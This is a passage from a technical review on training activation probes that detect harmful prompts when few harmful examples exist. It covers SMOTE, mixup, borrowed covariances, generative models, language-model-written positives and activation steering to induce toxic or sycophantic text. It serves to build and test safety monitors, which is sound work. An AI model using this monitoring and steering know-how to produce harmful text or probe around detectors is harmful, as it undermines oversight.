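This gap, like the distance between a class's training and test means, is partly sampling error, because a small sample has a narrower range than a large one from the same distribution. For a normally distributed coordinate, the largest of 50 training values is on average 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 test values is 3.2 above it.

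The paper's method, Expansive Over-Sampling, widens the range by using majority examples as partners. It first trains the network on the imbalanced data and extracts the representations. Next, it finds minority examples with members of other classes among their ten nearest neighbours, pairs them with these "nearest enemies" and creates new minority points from the pairs. It then retrains the last layer for ten passes through the enlarged set.

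The paper is inconsistent about where the new points go. The text places them between the minority example and the enemy, but the pseudo-code adds a multiple of the difference "example minus enemy" to the example, which moves the point away from the enemy. Suppose the harmful prompt at (1, 3), with a score of 3, has a harmless neighbour at (0, 1), with a score of −2. A half step towards the neighbour gives (0.5, 2), with a score of 0.5. A half step away from it gives (1.5, 4), with a score of 5.5. Training on the first point forces a probe to adjust its boundary, but the second point is well inside the region that the probe already classifies as harmful.

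The table gives balanced accuracy for networks first trained with either plain cross-entropy or LDAM, the loss with larger margins for rare classes. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

| Data set | Ratio | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, then SMOTE | Cross-entropy, then Expansive Over-Sampling | LDAM | LDAM, then Expansive Over-Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
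| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 72.6% | 73.9% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 78.7% |
| House numbers | 100 | 88.1% | 89.4% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 56.9% | 57.6% | 57.9% | 58.1% | 57.3% |
| Hair colour | 40 | 76.0% | 79.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% | 80.6% |

Expansive Over-Sampling beat SMOTE on all four data sets, but by less than two percentage points. These advantages could be due to chance, because results differed by up to two points among the three selections of training images the researchers tried before choosing one for the experiments. On CIFAR-10, changing the loss to LDAM helped more than either form of oversampling. The researchers didn't retrain the last layer with copied examples, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the new points and how much from retraining on balanced classes.

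The method's performance depends heavily on the representation. On CIFAR-10 pixels, it reached only 68.8%, worse than no oversampling. Interpolating late also cut training time to 44 minutes, compared with 127 when oversampling the pixels, because only the small last layer had to process the enlarged set.

### Mixing labels as well as vectors

Mixup is a general training method for neural networks that researchers later adapted to imbalanced data. It takes two training examples of any class and mixes both their inputs and their labels:

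x_new = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

y_new = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

A mixture of 40% of a harmless example and 60% of a harmful one therefore gets the label "60% harmful". Remix, an adaptation for imbalanced data, labels a mixture as entirely minority if the minority example makes up more than half of it and the majority class is at least three times as large as the minority class. Remix would label the same mixture "100% harmful".

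Cheng and colleagues proposed a less abrupt correction called margin-aware mixup. It assigns the 50% label to the point where the class boundary should lie according to LDAM's theory. With 1,750 harmless and ten harmful examples, that point is a mixture of 78% of the harmless example and 22% of the harmful one. The label changes linearly on either side of it, so a mixture with 60% of the harmful example gets a label of about 75% harmful.

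They also built two intermediate methods to find out which feature of mixup matters. The first, SMOTE-Mix, mixes an image only with a near neighbour of its own class. The second, Neighbor-Mix, also allows neighbours from other classes and mixes the labels accordingly. The table shows their accuracy on a balanced CIFAR-10 test set after training on classes of gradually declining size, with an imbalance ratio of 100.

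| Training method | Late class weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 71.2% |
| SMOTE | No | 72.7% |
| Mixup | No | 74.0% |
| Ordinary training | Yes | 75.1% |
| SMOTE-Mix | Yes | 77.5% |
| Neighbor-Mix | Yes | 80.4% |
| Remix | Yes | 81.8% |
| Mixup | Yes | 82.1% |
| Margin-aware mixup | Yes | 82.3% |

Restricting the partner to the same class gave the smallest improvement over late class weights, and allowing any partner gave the largest. The special labels of Remix and margin-aware mixup made almost no difference here. At a ratio of 300, margin-aware mixup reached 74.9%, slightly above ordinary mixup's 73.4%.

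These experiments mixed images rather than latent vectors, and trained whole networks. Mixup also improves networks on balanced data, so part of the gain is probably unrelated to the shortage of minority examples. Still, the results suggest that mixing examples from different classes helps more than adding points inside the minority class. For a linear probe, the geometry of interpolation explains why.

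### Two thirds of the variance

Suppose that the seed and partner are independent draws from a minority class with mean μ and variance σ² in some coordinate. For a fixed λ, the new point is (1 − λ)x_i + λx_j. Its mean is μ, and its variance is

[ (1 − λ)² + λ² ] · σ²

When λ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, λ² and (1 − λ)² each average 1/3, so the synthetic points have only two thirds of the true variance, although their mean is correct. Blagus and Lusa (2013) derived this result and examined its consequences in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*.

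SMOTE selects a neighbour because it is close to the seed, so the two parents aren't independent draws. If their correlation is ρ, the variance factor becomes 2/3 + ρ/3. As ρ approaches 1, the variance approaches the correct value, but the new points become almost copies of the old ones. In simulations by Blagus and Lusa, neighbours were positively correlated in low-dimensional data, but independence was a good enough approximation in high-dimensional data. A probe with ten positives in 4,096 dimensions is probably closer to the high-dimensional case, although correlated activations reduce the effective number of dimensions.

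The lost variance severely affects a classifier that assigns each input to the class of its nearest training example. Suppose, as in the earlier example with class means, that the 4,096 coordinates are independent and have a variance of 1. The expected squared distance between a new prompt and a real training prompt of the same class is 4,096 × 2, or 8,192. For a synthetic point of the same class, it is 4,096 × 5/3, or about 6,827. If the training point belongs to the other class, a distance of 4 between the class means adds only 16 to these figures. Almost every harmless prompt would then have a synthetic harmful point as its nearest neighbour, so the classifier would flag nearly everything. Blagus and Lusa saw this in simulations with as few as 300 variables. SMOTE helped their nearest-neighbour classifiers only after they had selected a small number of variables.

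SMOTE hardly affects methods based on class means, because it preserves the mean. If every positive serves as a partner equally often, the 1,740 synthetic points have the same expected average as the ten positives. The mass-mean probe's w therefore stays almost the same, and still has the large error that comes from having only ten positives. Blagus and Lusa also tested penalised logistic regression, the usual type of probe, on simulated data with 1,000 variables and 80 training examples. SMOTE reduced its bias towards the majority class by an almost negligible amount, and AUROC stayed about the same.

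*Supervised Machine Learning Based Noninvasive Prediction of Atrial Flutter Mechanism*, a study of heart rhythms, modifies SMOTE by multiplying every step by 3/2. With s as the step, the variance factor is the average of (1 − s)² + s². For s drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.5, this average is 1 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 1, so when the parents are independent, the correction restores the variance exactly. A third of the new points lie beyond the partner. But all of them lie on lines through the original positives, so the correction adds no variation in directions that the ten positives don't already span.

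### Why a hard-margin probe does not move

For any linear probe, the score of an interpolated point is a weighted average of its parents' scores:

z(x_new) = (1 − λ)·z(x_i) + λ·z(x_j)

An average of two values cannot be lower than the smaller one, so every synthetic point scores at least as high as its lower-scoring parent. This holds for every w and b and in any number of dimensions.

A hard-margin probe must give every harmful training example a score of at least 1. If two harmful examples reach that score, so does every point between them. The synthetic points therefore don't rule out any boundary that the real examples allow, and the solution stays the same. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to the direction of this solution on separable data, so adding 1,740 SMOTE points or 1,740 copies would not change the direction it eventually reaches.

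Before convergence, or with a penalty on the weights, synthetic points act roughly like a class weight, but with less emphasis on the difficult positives. The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the score, so its average along a segment cannot exceed the average of its values at the two ends. For the parents with scores of 3 and 1, an equal number of copies of each has an average loss of 0.181, while points spread evenly between them have an average loss of 0.145. Copying therefore gives more weight in training to the positives that the probe nearly misses.

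The result applies to all variants that keep new points on the segment between two positives, including Borderline-SMOTE and ADASYN in their usual forms. It holds regardless of which positives are used as seeds or how many points each one produces. Changing a hard-margin probe requires either a synthetic point outside the convex hull of the positives or a different loss.

Extrapolation can place synthetic points outside the segment between two known positives. With a step of 1.35, the modified SMOTE moves from (1, 3) past (3, 1) to (3.7, 0.3), where the score is 0.3. That point could change the boundary. The change would be a useful correction if harmful prompts occur there, but the two known positives provide no evidence that they do. The original pseudo-code can also leave the segment because it draws a separate random number for each coordinate, but its results depend on the choice of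 axes. Rotating the latent space would produce different synthetic points, even though the distances between prompts would stay the same.

Expansive Over-Sampling leaves the minority region when it moves towards a majority example. The risk of mislabelling is greatest near the end of the step. At 90% of the way from the harmful prompt at (1, 3) to the harmless one at (0, 1), the method labels (0.1, 1.2) as harmful, although it is almost identical to the harmless vector. For a detector of harmful prompts, the nearest majority examples are likely to be harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as questions about how to defend against an attack. Training the probe to flag points near them could cause too many false positives if it may flag only one harmless prompt in a thousand.

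Mixup gives interpolated points soft labels. The loss on a point labelled 50% grows without limit as its score moves away from zero in either direction, which keeps w finite even when the original examples are separable. The probe therefore need not converge to the maximum-margin solution. The risk is milder than with a hard label, but mixup still assumes that the probability of harm changes in a fixed way between the two classes, wherever the true boundary lies.

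The limit doesn't apply to classifiers that are nonlinear in the vectors. A small neural network can curve its boundary into the space between positives, and synthetic points there can prevent that. The limit also doesn't apply to DeepSMOTE when a network re-encodes the decoded examples, because their new representations don't have to lie between those of the parents.

### A test on frozen ship images

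The closest recent test of interpolation on frozen representations used satellite radar images. In *Enhancing Foundation Models for Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification via Targeted Oversampling*, Awais, Reggiannini and Moroni (2026) classified 7,537 images of ships into six types. They extracted representations from two pretrained networks, DOFA and SAR-JEPA, without changing the networks' weights. They then used one of four SMOTE variants to triple the number of training examples in the four rare classes, and trained a three-layer neural network on the enlarged set.

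ADASYN worked best for DOFA, raising macro-F1 from 34.4 to 38.6. SVM-SMOTE, which creates points near the boundary of a support vector machine, worked best for SAR-JEPA, raising macro-F1 from 25.9 to 32.3. All eight combinations improved on the baseline except SMOTE-ENN with DOFA, which scored 33.9. The table shows each class's F1 score for the best variants.

| Ship type | Images | DOFA | DOFA with ADASYN | SAR-JEPA | SAR-JEPA with SVM-SMOTE |
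|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 5,303 | 73.2 | 82.5 | 63.6 | 82.5 |
| Tanker | 1,825 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 44.6 | 40.1 |
| Dredging | 142 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 11.2 | 13.5 |
| Fishing | 139 | 27.5 | 24.7 | 22.9 | 39.9 |
| Passenger | 66 | 25.0 | 38.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Tug | 62 | 19.0 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 21.6 |

With DOFA, passenger ships were the only rare class that clearly benefited, and fishing vessels and tugs did slightly worse. With SAR-JEPA, fishing vessels and tugs improved a lot, but the classifier recognised no passenger ships in any of the three runs. Awais and colleagues suggest that interpolation fails when a rare class is fragmented or overlaps with other classes. The results fit this explanation, but the test set contained only about seven passenger ships and six tugs, so one image could change recall by about 15 percentage points. All three runs also used the same split between training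 and test images.

Surprisingly, cargo ships, the largest class, account for about half of the total F1 gain in the DOFA columns, although the researchers added no cargo examples. Overall accuracy rose from 60.7% to 72.4% with ADASYN, and from 48.0% to 71.2% for SAR-JEPA with SVM-SMOTE. Both baselines were worse than always answering "cargo", which would give about 70%. Awais and colleagues attribute all improvements to the changed training distribution. But tripling four classes that together make up 5% of the data should, if anything, draw predictions away from cargo, so the baseline training may have had some other problem that oversampling happened to reduce.

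The study did not test copied examples, class weights or adjusted thresholds. Its results show that scores on frozen representations can improve when interpolation is used, but a simpler correction might have improved them just as much.

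## How can a model learn to generate minority representations?

A generator estimates how the whole minority class is distributed and draws new vectors from that estimate, whereas interpolation only produces points between known positives. Ten positives determine very little of that distribution, so the rest must come from other classes or the model's assumptions.

### Borrowing the spread of other classes

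The simplest generator is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For vectors with 4,096 entries, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Ten positives vary around their average in at most nine directions, so the estimated variance in the other 4,087 directions is zero.

*Spectral-Aware Analytic Class-Incremental Learning for Long-Tailed Distributions* (2026) discusses two ways to fill in the missing variance. Covariance shrinkage adds a regularisation term, which the paper criticises as "blind noise" because it ignores the shape of the class. Covariance transfer borrows from a class with many examples:

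Σ_new = Σ_rare + β·Σ_common

where β sets how much to borrow. Yang, Liu and Xu (2021), in *Free Lunch for Few-shot Learning*, also borrow part of the mean. Their method, distribution calibration, takes a labelled example x of the rare class and finds the k well-populated classes whose means lie closest to it. It then computes

μ' = (x + sum of the k means) / (k + 1)

Σ' = (sum of the k covariance matrices) / k + α

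and draws new vectors from the normal distribution with this mean and covariance. The constant α, added to every entry of the matrix, widens the distribution. If there are several labelled examples, the method repeats the calculation for each and draws equally from the results.

In the two-dimensional latent space used earlier, take the harmful prompt at (1, 3) and two related classes with means (2, 1) and (3, 2). The calibrated mean is (2, 2). Suppose the related classes have an average variance of 2 in each coordinate and no correlation, and that α is 0.2. Σ' then has variances of 2.2 and a covariance of 0.2. The probe z = x₁ + 2x₂ − 4 gives the new mean a score of 2, and the variance of the scores is

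1²·2.2 + 2²·2.2 + 2·1·2·0.2 = 11.8

The standard deviation is therefore about 3.4, and 28% of the generated vectors have a score below zero. Training on these vectors can move the boundary of a hard-margin probe, which SMOTE points cannot do. Whether this improves the probe depends on whether real harmful prompts fall in the same region.

### How much the samples add

Yang and colleagues tested the method on image representations. For one data set, miniImageNet, they trained a network on 64 well-populated classes and then used it to represent images from 20 other classes. They took the square root of every entry in these representations to make the distributions closer to normal. Each test task covered five of the new classes, with one or five labelled images per class for training a logistic regression. The table shows average accuracy over 10,000 tasks.

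| Square root | Generated vectors | One image per class | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 56.4% | 79.0% |
| Yes | No | 64.3% | 81.3% |
| No | Yes | 63.7% | 82.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 68.6% | 82.9% |

The 12-point gain that the paper highlights is the difference between the first and last rows with one image per class. The square root alone, which creates no examples, provides almost eight of those points. When both classifiers use the square root, the generated vectors add 4.3 points with one image per class and 1.6 with five. These tasks are also balanced, with equally few examples of every class, so they don't measure false alarms on a large majority class.

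For a linear probe, a developer may not need to draw samples. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, logistic regression trained on unlimited samples converges to the direction of linear discriminant analysis, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which the developer can compute directly from the class means μ₊ and μ₋ and the covariance. Suppose the means differ by 3 in one coordinate and by 2 in another, with variances of 9 and 1. The mass-mean probe uses the difference in means, w = (3, 2), which separates the classes by 1.4 standard deviations. Knowing Σ allows the developer to divide each difference by its variance, which gives w = (0.33, 2) and increases the separation to 2.2.

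Yang and colleagues also classified images directly from the calibrated distributions. With one image per class, accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 68.6% for logistic regression trained on samples, so most of the benefit did not require sampling.

In the running example, the covariance would have to come from harmless prompts. But the representations of 1,750 prompts vary in at most 1,749 directions, which is fewer than their number of dimensions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. Unlabelled traffic could supply the missing variation without further labelling, since almost all of it is harmless.

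None of this corrects the error in the average of the ten positives. Borrowing a mean from harmless prompts wouldn't help either. If both related classes had the same mean as the negatives, μ' would lie two thirds of the way from x to that mean. Then μ' − μ₋ would be a third as long but point in the same direction, so the mass-mean probe would rank prompts as before. A borrowed mean can improve the direction only if it comes from related kinds of harm. A developer who has many examples of those could also add them to the training set as positives.

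### When the borrowed covariance is wrong

Covariance transfer assumes that similar classes vary in similar ways. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the variance of the Arctic fox has a similarity of 97% to that of the white wolf, 70% to that of the lion and 11% to that of the beer bottle. In three example classes, calibration also improved accuracy less when the nearest well-populated class was less similar. Accuracy rose by 21% for the malamute, whose nearest well-populated class had a similarity of 93%, and by 10% for the ant, whose nearest had a similarity of 71%.

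*Spectral-Aware Analytic Class-Incremental Learning for Long-Tailed Distributions* illustrates the risk with dogs and platypuses. Photographs of dogs vary widely, so generating platypus vectors with the same variance could produce vectors that resemble those of dogs. The paper proposes a rival method, but its objection also applies to prompts. Harmless prompts range from recipes to tax questions, so they probably vary much more than prompts about cyberattacks along directions that represent subject matter. A generator that gave the cyberattack class this variance would produce some vectors that resemble recipes but are labeled harmful.

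How a method selects related classes also matters. *Adaptive Distribution Calibration for Few-Shot Learning with Hierarchical Optimal Transport* (2022) criticises Yang and colleagues for representing each well-populated class by its plain average when measuring closeness. The paper argues that individual examples contribute differently to the class boundary, so it weights them using optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions at the lowest total cost.

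Researchers have also tried to avoid inappropriate variance by looking for a donor class in a larger data set. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Biased Distribution in VFM-derived Latent Space via Cross-Domain Geometric Consistency*, used representations from CLIP and DINOv2, two pretrained vision models. They found that classes with similar means also tended to have similar main directions of variation, even across data sets. For most of their tests on imbalanced data, they matched each rare class to its most similar ImageNet class and added noise along that class's directions:

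x_new = x + sum over k of ε_k·λ_k·ξ_k

Here ξ_k is a direction, λ_k is the variance along it, and ε_k is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The formula should use √λ_k to reproduce the borrowed variance, but as printed it uses λ_k. This makes the noise too wide in directions where the variance is above 1 and too narrow where it is below 1. For example, a variance of 4 gives a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, and a variance of 0.04 gives a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.2.

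On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the method raised accuracy from 76.2% to 83.5% with DINOv2 and from 49.6% to 78.9% with CLIP. But Ma and colleagues also sampled rare classes more often during training, which the baseline apparently did not do, so the noise may explain only part of the gain. On an imbalanced version of ImageNet, the method raised CLIP's accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images from 35.7% to 60.4%. CLIP reached 66.4% on those classes without any training on the data set, so the enlarged training set recovered only part of the accuracy that CLIP lost on rare classes through imbalanced training.

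Other methods borrow different information. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes FASA, which models every class as a normal distribution and takes missing variances from common classes. *Feature Space Augmentation for Long-Tailed Data* (Chu, Bian and colleagues, 2020) borrows parts of actual examples. An image network computes a vector for each location in a picture, and the method combines vectors from locations that identify a rare class with less specific ones from the classes most easily confused with it. *PI-H2T* (2025) mixes vectors from common classes into those of rare classes while recalibrating the classifier. Both mixing methods rely on common classes sharing useful variation with the rare one.

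### Variational, adversarial and diffusion models

A neural network can learn non-Gaussian distributions, such as that of a class with several clusters. The usual approach is to train one conditional generator on all classes, with the class label c as an input. The generator can then learn from the majority class how latent vectors generally vary.

A conditional variational autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. For each vector x, the encoder computes the mean m and standard deviation s of every entry in a short code. Training draws a code u from this distribution, and the decoder D tries to reconstruct x from u and c. It minimises

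|x − D(u, c)|² + β·½·sum of (m² + s² − log s² − 1)

where the sum runs over the entries of the code. The second term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. To generate a positive, the developer draws a code from that distribution and decodes it with the harmful label. If the decoder learns to ignore the code, its best output under squared error is the class average. Every generated positive would then be the same vector, so the samples would vary even less than SMOTE's.

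A conditional generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns random numbers u and a label c into a vector, and the discriminator Q estimates the probability that a vector is real. Q is trained to raise, and G to lower, the value

E[ log Q(x, c) ] + E[ log(1 − Q(G(u, c), c)) ]

The developer then draws u at random and computes G(u, harmful). A common failure is mode collapse, in which many values of u produce nearly the same vector. If the positives include several kinds of attack, the generator may produce only one. The discriminator can also memorise ten positives and reject everything else, which leaves the generator with little useful feedback.

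A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes each vector x with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t·x + √(1 − a_t)·ε

As t increases, a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0. A network learns to predict the noise ε from x_t, t and the label. To generate a positive, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the predicted noise, using the harmful label at every step.

All three types of model can also copy their training data. For diffusion, the mathematics shows how. Given a noisy vector, the denoiser that minimises the training error estimates the clean vector as a weighted average of the training positives, with weights proportional to

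e^( −|x_t − √a_t·x_i|² / (2(1 − a_t)) )

Suppose the only positives are (1, 3) and (3, 1), a_t is 0.64 and the noisy vector is (1.2, 2.0). The weights are 97% and 3%, so the estimated clean vector is (1.06, 2.94). As the noise decreases further, the weight on the nearest positive approaches 100%. A perfectly trained model would therefore return its training positives. The model generates new examples only because it fits imperfectly, and these may or may not vary in the way real harmful prompts do.

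Training on imbalanced data can also bias the generator towards the majority class. Ten positives among 1,760 examples contribute only 0.6% of the loss, so ignoring the label raises the loss very little. The generator may then produce ordinary harmless vectors even when given the harmful label. Showing each positive 175 times as often would increase the loss from ignoring the label, but would also make the generator more likely to memorise the positives.

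### A latent-diffusion experiment

In *Latent-based Diffusion Model for Long-tailed Recognition*, Han, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers partly on generated representations. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained a ResNet-32 on the imbalanced images and extracted a 64-dimensional vector from each image. They trained a conditional diffusion model on these vectors, then fine-tuned the last layer of the classifier on both real and generated vectors, weighting the average loss on the generated vectors by 0.05. For ImageNet-LT, an imbalanced subset of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 images per class, they used a ResNet-10.

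They tested the method with plain cross-entropy, a label-shift correction (a form of logit adjustment) and WCDAS, which changes how the classifier compares directions in the latent space. Each cell shows accuracy before and after adding generated vectors.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ratio 100 | CIFAR-100, ratio 100 | ImageNet-LT, all classes | ImageNet-LT, rarest classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.5% → 76.3% | 41.3% → 43.3% | 35.8% → 37.2% | 4.4% → 7.3% |
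| Label-shift correction | 80.9% → 82.8% | 48.6% → 49.8% | 41.7% → 42.2% | 20.3% → 23.7% |
| WCDAS | 84.7% → 86.3% | 51.0% → 51.9% | 44.6% → 44.8% | 23.3% → 23.4% |

The generated vectors helped in every comparison, but correcting for class frequencies helped much more. On the rarest ImageNet-LT classes, the label-shift correction alone raised accuracy from 4.4% to 20.3%, while generated vectors alone raised it to 7.3%. Using generated vectors with the correction added another 3.4 points, but using them with WCDAS added only 0.1. Han and colleagues report no repeated runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

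The CIFAR results also come from the choice of classes to augment that performed best in a comparison. On CIFAR-10 with the label-shift correction, generating vectors only for the rarest classes raised accuracy by 1.9 points, while generating them for all classes raised it by 0.4.

Part of the gain may come from class weighting. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the three smallest CIFAR-10 classes make up about 2% of the training images. Adding generated vectors for only these classes, with a total weight equal to 5% of the real data's, would more than triple the classes' weight in training. A control that gave copied vectors the same extra weight would show how much of the gain comes from weighting, but the study has no such control.

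Training a classifier on generated vectors alone gives some indication of their quality. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, this reduced accuracy from 48.6% to 32.2% with the label-shift correction, but only from 51.0% to 50.4% with WCDAS. The diffusion model evidently reproduced the useful structure of some representations much better than others.

Han and colleagues also generated whole images, which gave 73.9% on CIFAR-10 with plain cross-entropy, compared with 76.3% for generated vectors. They suggest that a small data set may be enough to learn the lower-dimensional latent space but not to generate realistic images. However, their latent space had only 64 dimensions, while an activation of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. *DiffuLT* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also generates images, using a diffusion model trained only on the imbalanced data, but filters out harmful samples before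 training the classifier.

### What each method needs

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. *Synthetic Feature Augmentation Improves Generalization Performance of Language Models* (2025) generates minority vectors in a language model's embedding space, using either SMOTE or a variational autoencoder. A developer choosing between generators for a probe would face roughly these requirements:

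| Generator | Positives | Related classes | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution with borrowed covariance | One to five per class in Yang and colleagues' tests | Essential, with similar variation | Matrix calculations, no network to train |
| Variational autoencoder | Probably more than a few dozen, unless other classes supply the variation | Useful for training a shared decoder | Two networks, then one decoding step per sample |
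| GAN | Probably more than a few dozen, with every cluster represented | Useful for training a shared generator | Two competing networks, then one generating step per sample |
| Diffusion model | As few as five in the smallest class in Han and colleagues' tests, with small gains | Useful for training a shared denoiser | One denoising network, then many steps per sample (500 in Han and colleagues' CIFAR tests) |

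Computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle in the running case, since Han and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The shortage of positives also makes a generator hard to check, because ten held-out examples are too few to tell whether it covers the whole class.

The generated samples are also difficult to inspect, because none of these generators produces text. Even the decoder of a variational autoencoder returns another activation. To read a generated positive, a developer would need a separate model that turns latent vectors into prompts. Bystroński, Hołysz and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, *SMOTExT*, which interpolates between the BERT embeddings of two texts and uses a language model to write a text from the result. They call the work preliminary and support it only with qualitative examples. Even a readable prompt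 would not fully validate the generated vector, because encoding the prompt again could give a different vector.

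## How are new harmful texts generated to train a detector?

A developer can have a language model write new harmful prompts, then encode them with the monitored model and add the resulting activations to the training set as positives. The monitored model produces each of these activations from an actual input, whereas generators in latent space may produce vectors that no input would. A new prompt can also score lower than all the known positives and so move a hard-margin probe, which SMOTE points cannot do. If the developer replaces the monitored model, they can encode the same texts with the new one, whereas generated vectors fit only the model they came from.

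People can also read the generated texts, so a reviewer can remove a prompt that turns out to be harmless or notice that a fifth of the prompts are near copies of one another. Perhaps more importantly, a language model can write about topics missing from the positive examples. If all ten positives are about cyberattacks, the model can still write about fraud from a short description, because its training data included text about fraud. A generator of vectors has to take such information from other labelled classes.

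Methods differ in how closely they follow the real positives. Paraphrasing and back-translation (translating a text into another language and back) keep the content of an example and change its wording. In LLM upsampling, a language model writes new examples similar to the real positives it is given. Tyagi and Heimersheim tried this with one to ten real positives. Other methods generate examples from a written description of the class, without any real positives. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) generate explanations of real posts rather than new posts. Language models write some explanations that argue for the correct label and some that argue for a wrong one, and are then trained to prefer those for the correct label.

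Developers train most chat models to refuse to write harmful text, so a model asked for harmful examples may decline or write something too bland to be labelled harmful.

### Steering a model while it writes

Activation steering doesn't ask for harmful text. It changes the activations of the writing model by adding a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength λ:

h ← h + λv

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text written this way can train a detector. It studied four faults in model responses: unfaithfulness (claims that a supplied document doesn't support), toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). The detector was a fine-tuned language model, Mistral-7B, so the results apply only indirectly to probes on prompts.

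To find v, they took 128 responses with the fault and 128 without it, and recorded the last-token activations at every layer of OLMo-2, an open language model. They compared four ways of turning these activations into a vector:

- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) subtracts the average activation without the fault from the average with it.
- Normalised CAA rescales this difference to length 1, so that λ alone determines the strength.
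- Logistic regression supplies its weight vector.
- A recursive feature machine fits a nonlinear classifier several times, each time giving more weight to the directions that affect its output most, and supplies the most important direction.

CAA's vector is the w of a mass-mean probe, and the logistic regression is an ordinary linear probe, so steering uses a probe's direction to generate text instead of detecting it. The steering vector v has the same sampling error as w, so if ten positives give a w that points mostly in a random direction, v will be equally poor. Deshpande and colleagues cite earlier work in which a handful of pairs was enough, but they used 128 real positives to compute the vectors and another 100 for tuning.

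The main experiments steered all layers at once, at the last token of every generation step. They used prompts for ordinary, good responses, so that any fault would come from the steering.

### What stronger steering does to the texts

With four faults, four methods, ten strengths and two model sizes (7 and 32 billion parameters), Deshpande and colleagues generated 320 sets of responses to 100 prompts each. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how clearly each response showed the fault, which they call steering success. A separate reward model rated coherence. They also measured diversity in three ways:

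- MTLD measures the variety of words within one response, as the average length of a passage before repeated words push the share of distinct words below a fixed level.
- The compression ratio is the size of a whole set of responses divided by its size after file compression. Repeated phrases compress well, so a high ratio means low diversity.
- N-gram diversity is the share of short word sequences in the set that are distinct.

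MTLD can miss repetition across responses, the problem that matters most for training. If a model wrote the same response with varied vocabulary 100 times, MTLD would be high, but the set would contain only one distinct example, and the other 99 copies would act as a class weight. The compression ratio and n-gram diversity detect this repetition because they compare responses with one another.

Stronger steering made the faults clearer and the text less coherent. It also reduced diversity across the set in seven of the eight combinations of fault and model size, all except sycophancy in the smaller model. The correlation between diversity and steering strength λ was as strong as −0.93, but each correlation was computed from only ten strengths, so the exact values are uncertain. Diversity within single responses fell less, and hardly at all for unfaithfulness and toxicity. Steering mostly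 shortened the smaller model's responses and lengthened the larger model's.

The 7-billion-parameter model scored significantly better than the 32-billion-parameter model on a combined measure of success, coherence and diversity in eight of the 16 combinations of fault and method, and significantly worse in two. Deshpande and colleagues therefore used only the smaller model to train detectors.

### Replacing the real positives

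For each detector, they replaced all the real positives in the training set with steered responses and kept the real negatives. Four faults, four methods and seven strengths gave 112 detectors. For comparison, they trained two more detectors per fault, one on the real positives and one on responses from a model told to show the fault. They refined the instructions for that model over four to six rounds. The table shows AUROC on the test data.

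| Fault | Positives / negatives | Real positives | Prompted positives | Best steered positives | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 812 / 812 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 809 / 809 | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 681 / 2,735 | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 1,500 / 1,500 | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

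Steering beat prompting on three of the four faults, but in only 29 of the 112 runs. The comparison also favours steering because it compares the highest of 28 test scores with the score of a single prompted run. A developer would have to choose a run without seeing the test scores. Choosing the run with the highest validation AUROC would still have beaten prompting on sycophancy and unfaithfulness, but would have scored slightly lower on hallucination (0.988 against 0.989).

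Deshpande and colleagues also steered one layer at a time, using normalised CAA on unfaithfulness with four layers and six strengths. They report that 12 of these 24 runs beat prompting, although only 11 do in their printed scores. They consider this slightly better than steering all layers, for which they give a rate of 12 in 28. But in the printed scores, all seven all-layer runs using normalised CAA on unfaithfulness beat prompting, so steering all layers looks more reliable. The best scores were almost equal, at 0.692 for one layer and 0.697 for all layers.

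Training on real positives gave the best detector for every fault. Deshpande and colleagues replaced real positives with steered responses partly because adding steered responses to the real data made little difference. When they were added, the detector reached roughly the same AUROC whether the steered text was good or bad, since it had already learned most of what it needed from the real examples. This suggests that steering helps little when a developer already has hundreds of real positives.

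The experiment doesn't cover a developer with ten real positives. It also doesn't include a detector trained only on the 228 real positives used for steering and tuning, so it can't show whether steering was a better use of them than ordinary training. Three of the four training sets were balanced, so class imbalance was barely a factor in the results.

### Choosing the strength

Training a detector for every possible strength is expensive, so Deshpande and colleagues looked for a score that predicts which texts will be useful. They propose the harmonic mean of success S, coherence C and diversity D:

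H = 3 / (1/S + 1/C + 1/D)

They first rescale each quantity to run from 0 to 1 across the strengths tested. H is a harmonic mean, so, like the F1 score, it is low if any one part is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. The table shows how several scores correlated with the detector's AUROC over the 28 runs for each fault.

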